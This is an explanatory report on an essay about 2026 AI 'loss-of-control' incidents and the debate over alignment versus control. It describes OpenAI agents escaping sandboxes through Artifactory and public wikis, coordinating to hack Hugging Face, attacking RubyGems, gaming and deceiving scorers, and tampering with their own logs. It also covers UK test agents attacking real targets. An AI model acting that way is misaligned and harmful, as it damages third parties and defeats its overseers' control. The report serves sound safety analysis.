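# The AI-as-Normal-Technology View of Loss-of-Control Incidents

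## The essay, its authors and the ideas behind it

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* is an essay of more than 13,000 words that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in their newsletter on September 14, 2026. It covers recent events in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, acted outside the limits their developers had set, without anyone directing them to. Kapoor and Narayanan call these loss-of-control incidents. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them on a test.

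AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have largely treated the incidents as a failure to give the models the right aims. Security practitioners, who defend computer systems, have largely blamed the companies for skipping basic precautions. In the essay's subtitle, Kapoor and Narayanan promise a middle ground between the two. In Part 1, they argue that better-behaved models alone will not prevent such incidents, and they discuss technical, organizational and policy measures for keeping agents within limits. Part 2 is about what more capable agents mean for cybersecurity, including agent swarms (large numbers of agents working at the same time and exchanging information). In Part 3, the authors describe how their views on AI safety have changed.

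Narayanan and Kapoor became known as critics of inflated expectations about AI. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk hostile to their later work, mentions their 2024 bestseller *AI Snake Oil*. Prospect magazine contrasted the two Princeton researchers with "AI prophets" such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. They are closer to the AI safety field than this contrast suggests. Kapoor was in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The two also do technical work on agents. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper they co-wrote which proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

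### *AI as Normal Technology*

The 2026 essay applies a framework from *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by the same authors that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published more than a year earlier, in April 2025. The title combines a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Normal technologies in this sense can transform societies, as electricity and the internet did. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, beyond the reach of the institutions that have managed earlier technologies. The word "normal" misled some readers, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

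The framework starts from the difference between inventing a technology and using it. A new method, such as the large language model, has to become a product, people and firms have to decide to use the product, and its use has to spread, which may require changes in how firms work or in the law. The speed of each stage is limited by different things. The authors' main example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. With self-driving cars, the limit was safety. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but cars took more than two decades to improve by a similar loop of practice and correction, because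 mistakes on a road can do serious harm. The authors therefore expected AI's economic and social effects to take decades, however fast the underlying methods improved.

They concluded from the same view that if AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and not while companies are developing it, then society has time to respond and many places to do so. That premise matters here because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The authors now say they paid too little attention to this stage.

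Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on AI systems to have good intentions. They describe loss of control as the result of three steps: AI systems become more capable; capable systems may acquire power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings; and powerful systems may escape human control. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, so prevention has to target one of the two later steps. People who expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at any mental task, doubt that anyone can keep such a system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on making sure that it would not act against human interests. The 2025 essay instead focuses on denying AI systems dangerous amounts of power, whatever their aims.

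The authors thought that people could do this without a technical breakthrough. They had little trust in either of two extremes. One is to leave safety decisions to the model. The other is to have a person approve every action, but in most settings either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the system loses out to a cheaper and less safe competitor. Many methods fall between these extremes, most of them borrowed from older branches of engineering. An operator can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. Automatic cut-offs can halt it when it crosses a preset threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible.

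This optimism was conditional. The authors wrote that control is much more tractable if AI systems do not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They also expected commercial pressure to motivate much of the effort to control AI, because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be good business, and they expected regulation to fill the gaps.

Kapoor and Narayanan were more doubtful about the model's own good behaviour, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. The same persuasive email may be marketing or the first step of a fraud. They called a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong aims a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They imagined a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, its owners would shut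 it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. One objection is that a cleverer system might behave well until it had power. Kapoor and Narayanan granted that leading models had already shown some deception, but regarded it as an engineering problem that AI could help to solve.

They recommended resilience, which means preparing a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They contrasted this with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Their objections to nonproliferation were partly practical, since the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also feared that a world dependent on a few models would be exposed to the same flaws everywhere, much as computer worms spread through the near-universal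 Windows systems of the 2000s. In cybersecurity, they expected AI to help defenders, who can search their own systems for weaknesses first, unless the offense-defense balance changed so that attacking systems became easier compared with defending them.

Some of these measures conflict with the precautions that a believer in superintelligence would want. Releasing models openly spreads defensive tools and reduces the power of a few companies, but it could also make a dangerous system impossible to recall. The authors acknowledged this and concluded that simple compromise between the two outlooks was unlikely to work as policy. Their offer of a middle ground in 2026 is therefore a little surprising, although it involves different parties and a different question, about particular events whose causes people can investigate.

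### Agents, sandboxes and tests

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer) or a browser. It issues a command, reads the result and issues another, often hundreds of times, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *AI escaped its sandbox*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong for people who have never used an agent, gives the ordinary reasons for caution. An agent may misunderstand its task and delete a database, or read a web page with malicious instructions and publish someone's passwords. Even if the chance of such a failure is small on any one run, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of runs.

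Developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. A sandbox is often a simulated computer with its own files and little or no internet access. An agent escapes when it finds a way, unintended by its designers, to affect things outside the sandbox. This can happen without the model itself moving. Many people take "escape" to mean that an AI copies itself to outside servers and runs there independently of the company that made it. The explainer distinguishes the two and describes the Hugging Face incident as a sandbox escape.

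Companies also use sandboxes for evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. An automated scorer usually marks the results, and the sandbox is also meant to keep the agent away from the answers and the scorer. In 2025 METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had altered the scoring program in one evaluation so that every answer counted as a success.

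Investigators can sometimes learn why an agent did such a thing from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before and while it acts. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, reproduces chains of thought in which o3 wrote that its instructions might be part of a test. This is useful to know but also a problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

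### Alignment and control

Alignment means giving a model a reliable tendency to do what its developers and users intend. AI control means the limits, monitoring and other safeguards around a model, meant to prevent harm even if the model is not aligned.

A shopkeeper faces the same choice. She can hire a cashier who would not steal from an open drawer, which is like alignment. She can also lock the till and count the money every night, which is like control and protects her whoever is on shift. Most shops do both because the two methods fail in different ways. Honesty is hard to verify, since a dishonest cashier may behave perfectly during a trial week. A lock is easier to inspect, but it only stops people who cannot pick it.

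The trial-week problem has already come up with AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the test results could not be reliable evidence of alignment. The lock-picking problem is the corresponding worry about control, since a sandbox that contains one generation of agents may not contain the next.

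Kapoor and Narayanan have used "control" in more than one sense. In 2025 they used it for all the ways people keep charge of AI, including alignment as one of many approaches. In the 2026 essay, they use "AI control" to mean security for AI agents, and they weigh investment in it against investment in alignment.

### The meanings of "loss of control"

The phrase "loss of control" covers events of very different severity. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews 130 works, draws out 12 concrete scenarios, and compares them by how much harm they involve and how hard it would be to stop the harm once it had begun. It then distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to meet a threshold the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though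 possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Apollo separates the three because a government that confuses them may overreact to small failures and prepare too little for large ones.

Bengio and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere. Their *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on scenarios in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and explicitly separates these from cases in which present systems misbehave. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people depend on AI so heavily that they no longer decide much for themselves.

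Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature does not define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition separates losing control of an AI system from losing control of the things people care about, such as a dependable supply of food. The first does not necessarily cause the second, and control at a low level can fail while control at higher levels survives. For example, an AI company may lose control of its agents for several days while society can still investigate the company and change the law.

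The incidents in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay are mild examples of loss of control. Agents left their sandboxes or got around restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the resulting harms as relatively small, which would make them Deviations on Apollo's scale. No one has permanently lost power to a machine, but many safety researchers see these incidents as early signs that this could happen. A reader can accept that OpenAI lost control of its agents and still doubt that humanity is on the way to losing control of AI. Much of the disagreement is about how strongly such incidents support that prediction.

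Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents mainly as a security problem, but one that decades-old security methods cannot fully solve. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that keeping more capable agents under control will take new research, usable tools and companies organized to adopt them. They expect additional investment in control to do more good than additional investment in alignment. They also think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

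## What the agents did

The known incidents took place between May and July 2026, but the public didn't learn of them in the order they happened. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own in early August. In September, outside researchers uncovered two more cases at OpenAI, both begun in May.

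### Notes in a package store

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published on August 26, the trouble began in training. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using material behind several Google Drive links. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but it was, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying. One of the few tools it could reach was Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without contacting the internet directly. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a stray file behind.

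On May 12 another agent, unable to reach a protein database file it needed, deliberately left a message in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and started writing their own. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By May 26 agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access.

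Training encouraged this behaviour. When OpenAI later searched old chains of thought, it found that agents had been rewarded for getting through a badly built task by breaking into part of their environment. Such a reward makes a model more likely to do the same again. During one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack, such probing became more frequent, and agents passed data to one another without permission more often.

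### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of downloadable packages written in the programming language Ruby. On May 11, hundreds of malicious packages appeared there, and its maintainers closed new sign-ups for about four days, according to a Hacker News report quoted in Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, puts the number of packages at 2,000. Nobody outside OpenAI publicly connected the attack with the company until September 11, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed it to a swarm of OpenAI's internal agents.

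Many of the packages fetched public documents from UK government websites, apparently for something as mundane as a research exercise. But the agents also ran their own code on RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal users' API keys, the passcodes programs use to log in to a service. They did this through a flaw unknown to RubyGems, which closed it more than two months later. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the theft succeeded.

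The researchers' case for blaming OpenAI is circumstantial, since they had the packages but no chains of thought. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) goes through the evidence: many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, the code looked machine-written, and the agents sought the same kind of material, by similar means, as another group of agents that OpenAI has acknowledged as its own. Willison finds the last point the most convincing, and it is certainly less likely than a name to be a coincidence. According to Constantin, OpenAI responded that the tasks were benign. That may well be true, but it does not explain why, according to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems that it was responsible.

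### The German wiki

The acknowledged group was doing an ordinary web-search exercise that involved no hacking. Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, reconstructed the exercise from the agents' posts. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 45 minutes, and then only about a minute for each remaining question. An agent that already had another agent's answers would do better. OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to write to it anyway.

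The agents did most of their writing on DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous ten years. They made their first successful edit on May 24 and at first posted only lists of useful links. A moderator cleaned these up on June 2, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Activity rose sharply on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. The agents now addressed one another directly, pooled answers and shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. When the moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent noticed and made a backup page with a title that would come last.

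Von Arx and colleagues count about 18,000 posts. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters report more than 15,000 edits to DSEWiki (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The numbers probably differ because the agents also used other sites.

The researchers found all this in late August, while searching the web for traces of unauthorized agents, and published it on September 4. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI had already visited the wiki on June 21. The edits stopped the next day, except for a final burst on July 1 and 2. Another 33 addresses linked to the company appeared in the site's logs on June 26. Von Arx and colleagues infer that someone at OpenAI discovered the message board and shut the agents down. The timing makes this hard to doubt, but nobody can tell from server logs how senior that person was or whom they told.

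Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks before September and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false but confirmed the incident once the story was out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had found out. OpenAI described the case as similar to misalignment it had already disclosed and pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting such things. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

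So OpenAI knew before the outsiders published. It is unclear whether anyone responsible for security knew in June. If someone did, the company had more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face to ask what its other agents were doing.

Other researchers soon found more sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes about 30 edits the agents made to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and more than 100 messages they posted on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also used other people's API keys, left exposed online, to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The site's figures are public, and the researchers said the agents had not broken into a private FBI database.

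### A test with impossible questions

Meanwhile, agents were causing trouble in an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access, but switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so it could measure the most they could do.

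On June 26 agents taking this test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory out on July 4. Investigators then found the break-in, and OpenAI took the system offline, patched it and replaced it with a clean copy. When OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, the leaders of incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the company's account as a series of signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

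The clean copy removed the old messages but not what the main model had learned, because OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the earlier message board was running.

Many ExploitGym tasks are also impossible by mistake, because a program can contain the specified weakness and still offer no way to reach the flag through it. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of tasks have this problem. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, have never been solved by any model. That is lower than the creators' estimate, perhaps because models have obtained some of the "impossible" flags by routes that nobody intended. The unsolved tasks led to what followed, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board.

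### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account of the next six days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone. Late on July 8 (all times are UTC), an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, because the program threw away the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. It had noticed signs of other agents in Artifactory, so it left a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

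Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer and received full marks without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not using such a check, but much of what the agents did over the following days, including the attack itself, was an effort to get past one.

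On the morning of July 9, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to the new agent, which became an organizer. It and the agents working under it tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, make cheating look legitimate in the logs, and interfere with the scorer. Hundreds of agents took part. They named owners for pieces of work, posted "holds" on shared equipment, and gave each other time to veto risky steps, although one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After a case of mistaken identity, they began to sign important messages cryptographically.

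Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. One agent volunteered to try to force a restart of its system and said it would report back, but it sent no further messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning against repeating the test. Another agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run. A second agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent seems to have given in. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The tampering they detected was always on a small scale, but they cannot rule out subtler cases.

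The agents thought that records of other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that people had accidentally left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early on July 11 the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers leak internal files. Another agent reproduced the attack and posted instructions, and hundreds stopped their own work to join in. Around 16:00 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI estimates that the agents went from that one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

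At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but could not identify it. The rest continued less actively until July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out. One agent found that its stolen password no longer worked and reported this to the board.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not yet know either, and on July 17, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used the keys to regain administrator access, then took over a cluster of machines in OpenAI's own cloud, which set off an alarm. The next day, investigators found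 Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and realized that both companies were looking at the same intruder. Stopping it meant, among other things, removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

### How much the outside investigation can support

Most of the figures now quoted about the attack come from Wijk and colleagues. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

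The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts (complete records of what an agent read, wrote and did) and soon received 200 more. They objected that these might not be representative, and a check by OpenAI later showed that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their authors. They found the exact moment of writing for 93 and could link nearly all the rest to an agent in the set.

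No one could read so much text in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and could in principle have lied. Some of the numbers are therefore more reliable than others. The message count comes from simple text patterns, while the figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgment of what each agent was doing. That figure also includes preparations such as searching for exposed passwords.

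OpenAI also decided what the investigators could look into. It set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response, the later takeover of its own systems, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they mark. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

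Critics found these terms unacceptable. Nolan's report on the wiki quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

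The criticism applies more to the investigation's scope than to its findings. The investigators had nearly complete data on the events of July 8 to 13, tested its completeness, and published results unflattering to OpenAI. But they could not examine whether there was a wider pattern, and the wiki study showed one nine days after their report came out.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation, on July 21, was that the agents had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database" (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after having analysis agents sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both in mind. When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, it was the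 scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Still, their version fits the other events better, since the agents could already generate every flag they needed. Hugging Face has also become more cautious on this point. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on July 30 the company replaced its stronger wording about answer keys with a reference to apparent connections. But OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

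Twenty-one of the 100 also mentioned helping other agents. Many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some described this as altruism. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate where the habit came from. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings, which may be enough to explain it.

The agents knew they were not supposed to be doing this. They said so repeatedly in their chains of thought, and the investigators found no chain of thought in which an agent took the attack to be part of the assignment. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one agent reasoned. A few held back, but their scruples rarely changed much. One refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another had a password that would have let it delete Hugging Face's machines. It left them alone but kept looking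 around. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system).

A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did. Some noted that reporting was not their task, others that they had no obvious way to reach anyone, and none looked for one. The agents also did not seem to be hiding from people. They reasoned constantly about how to get past automated checks but rarely about how to avoid being noticed by a person. The clearest examples of the latter are fairly weak, such as a harmless-sounding label on a malicious code change. Much of the dispute between safety researchers and their critics is over what this pattern implies about the models' aims.

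### The British tests

AISI had its own incident less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out. Between July 25 and 28, it was testing seven models on two hacking challenges. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given them internet access, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains, and had switched off some of their safety filters, so no agent had to escape from anything. The agents were supposed to attack only the targets in the exercise, but some attacked real people and organizations.

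The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm outside its tests, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). The severity of the attempts still surprised the institute (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*).

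This case is much smaller than the others, but it matters because OpenAI neither made the main model nor ran the test. Whatever went wrong in July was therefore not limited to one company's training or network.

### Damage and open questions

Hugging Face was affected most. According to OpenAI's report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained several internal passwords, including some for the company's private network and messaging system. They also copied users' private data, including a large file from one user's account. An agent changed code in a private repository, but the change never reached the working product. During the attack, agents used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

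In other incidents, the agents mostly took up other people's time. RubyGems turned away new users for days, and a volunteer moderator on a German-language site spent part of June trying to delete pages faster than machines could write them.

On July 28 OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else comparable to the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. The wiki incident does not clearly contradict this, because the agents filled a neglected site with messages but did not take over anyone's servers. The RubyGems attack is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. If the attribution is right, OpenAI either had not found the attack in its own records more than two months after it happened, or had found it and did not consider it comparable.

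Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many more cases there are. OpenAI has described a retrospective review of millions of training and testing runs, but outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems cases from public traces alone. Some of the sites that agents used do not keep such traces. Without the chains of thought from those two cases, it is also impossible to tell whether the agents recognized that they were breaking the rules, as the July agents did. In early September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting such incidents.

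## The safety researchers' view: a failure of alignment

Safety researchers do not deny that OpenAI's sandbox had holes, but they are alarmed that hundreds of agents searched for the holes and went through. They also worry about a much larger danger than a breach at one company. For example, the title of a Redwood Research post that Kapoor and Narayanan cite begins "Are we existentially threatened by".

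Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, makes the argument in practical terms in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She calls working only on the security of test environments a "losing battle." She argues that a company can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they still have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find new holes.

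Safety researchers argue that the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. In their view, training taught the agents to behave this way because it rewards high scores, even though there isn't always a way to check how a model got them. Other agents did much the same during a web-search exercise, so the researchers conclude that the behavior extends beyond hacking tests and that more capable models will do it more and hide it better. Good evidence supports the claims about what the July agents knew and what happened in the search exercise. The explanation based on training is plausible but incomplete, and the claim about more capable models is a forecast.

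Words such as "want" and "motivation" are shorthand in this argument. It requires only that agents keep pursuing a result by whatever means are available to them, not that they be conscious.

### What the agents knew

ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other route. The agents understood this. Wijk and colleagues quote one that reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Yet when the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

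Clearer instructions or a more intelligent model might have solved the problem if the agents had misunderstood their task. But neither is an obvious fix for agents that understand the limits and break them anyway.

In his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A goal-aligned AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, while a value-aligned AI holds to high-level principles and acts reasonably even when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Pachocki adds that the boundary is blurry, because really caring about a goal includes working out what the person who set it intended. By that standard, the July agents failed even at goal alignment, though they pursued a passing score energetically. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack certain programs, and it would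 have learned nothing from a faked pass.

The agents did follow some rules. Pachocki notes that they kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking other rules that training had taught them in other settings. They also deferred to authority, though often to the wrong one. One agent that saw a private key exposed in some logs posted an urgent call for containment on the message board. Another, which had obtained passwords for a cloud computing service, concluded that it could explore what they gave access to because nobody on the board had told it to hold off. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents treated the board as a reasonable place to report a problem instead of telling a human.

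### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader, usually automated, scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Developers want good work, but the training process responds only to the score. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the work.

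Paul Christiano, who has worked on this problem for longer than most, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that both men think training on human ratings gives a model an incentive to score highly but does not teach it to care about helping people. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading.

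Impossible tasks make this much worse. If no honest attempt can succeed, only attempts that cheat can score, so training on the task can only strengthen cheating. OpenAI's old training records contain cases like this. ExploitGym was a test, so its broken tasks did not teach the July agents to cheat, but they gave agents that already had the habit a reason to cheat.

A grader that looks for cheating helps only partly, because it still rewards the cheating it misses. A model may therefore learn to cheat in ways the grader doesn't detect. Checks can also backfire without further training. The July agents wrongly expected a check, and instead of giving up, they tried to deceive it too.

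Developers also train good conduct directly, and Pachocki describes a weakness in each of the two main methods. The first method rewards a model during reinforcement learning when its actions comply with written principles. This works well on average but depends on whether training covered situations like those the model later meets. The second builds good tendencies into a model earlier, through the text it learns from. Enough later training on very hard objectives can undo this. The model still produces thoughts that sound well-meaning, but it learns to bend them towards whatever conclusion the task requires. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, which he does not name.

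This account of training fits the incidents, but no outsider has tested it. The scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose, so the direct evidence comes from the company. The investigators did establish that the main model was not a special version built to obey every request or to display dangerous tendencies. However, it had learned to be unusually persistent, and another developer might reasonably say that its own models have not.

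### The same conduct on a harmless task

An obvious objection is that OpenAI had told the July agents to hack, with its usual filters switched off.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has covered the incidents at length, thinks the German wiki incident refutes this argument. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) he calls it the definitive demonstration that "the underlying task can be fully harmless". The agents only had to look things up. But according to a list he quotes from Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who found their posts, they impersonated the site's owners, tried to exploit security flaws in the wiki and predict which questions they would get next, and set up signals to discover when someone would shut them down.

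The wiki may also show a habit passing from one exercise to another. The July agents began their message titles with "zz". Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agent that founded the board copied this from something it happened to see there, and that the others kept it because it put messages at the top of a list. Mowshowitz believes the prefix came from the earlier wiki episode, in which case the July agents had probably picked it up in training. Nobody has settled the question, and both explanations could be partly true.

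Mowshowitz compares the discovery of another message board to finding a second cockroach in a house, which should sharply raise one's estimate of how many there are. That is a fair guess about OpenAI, but the discovery is weaker evidence about AI in general, because agents that one company trained in the same months probably share the same faults. The British tests did involve another company's model, but the task was hacking, so none of this evidence shows another company's agents behaving this way on other kinds of task. The wiki agents' chains of thought are also missing, although agents that trade ways around a restriction presumably know that it exists.

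### Will more capable models behave worse?

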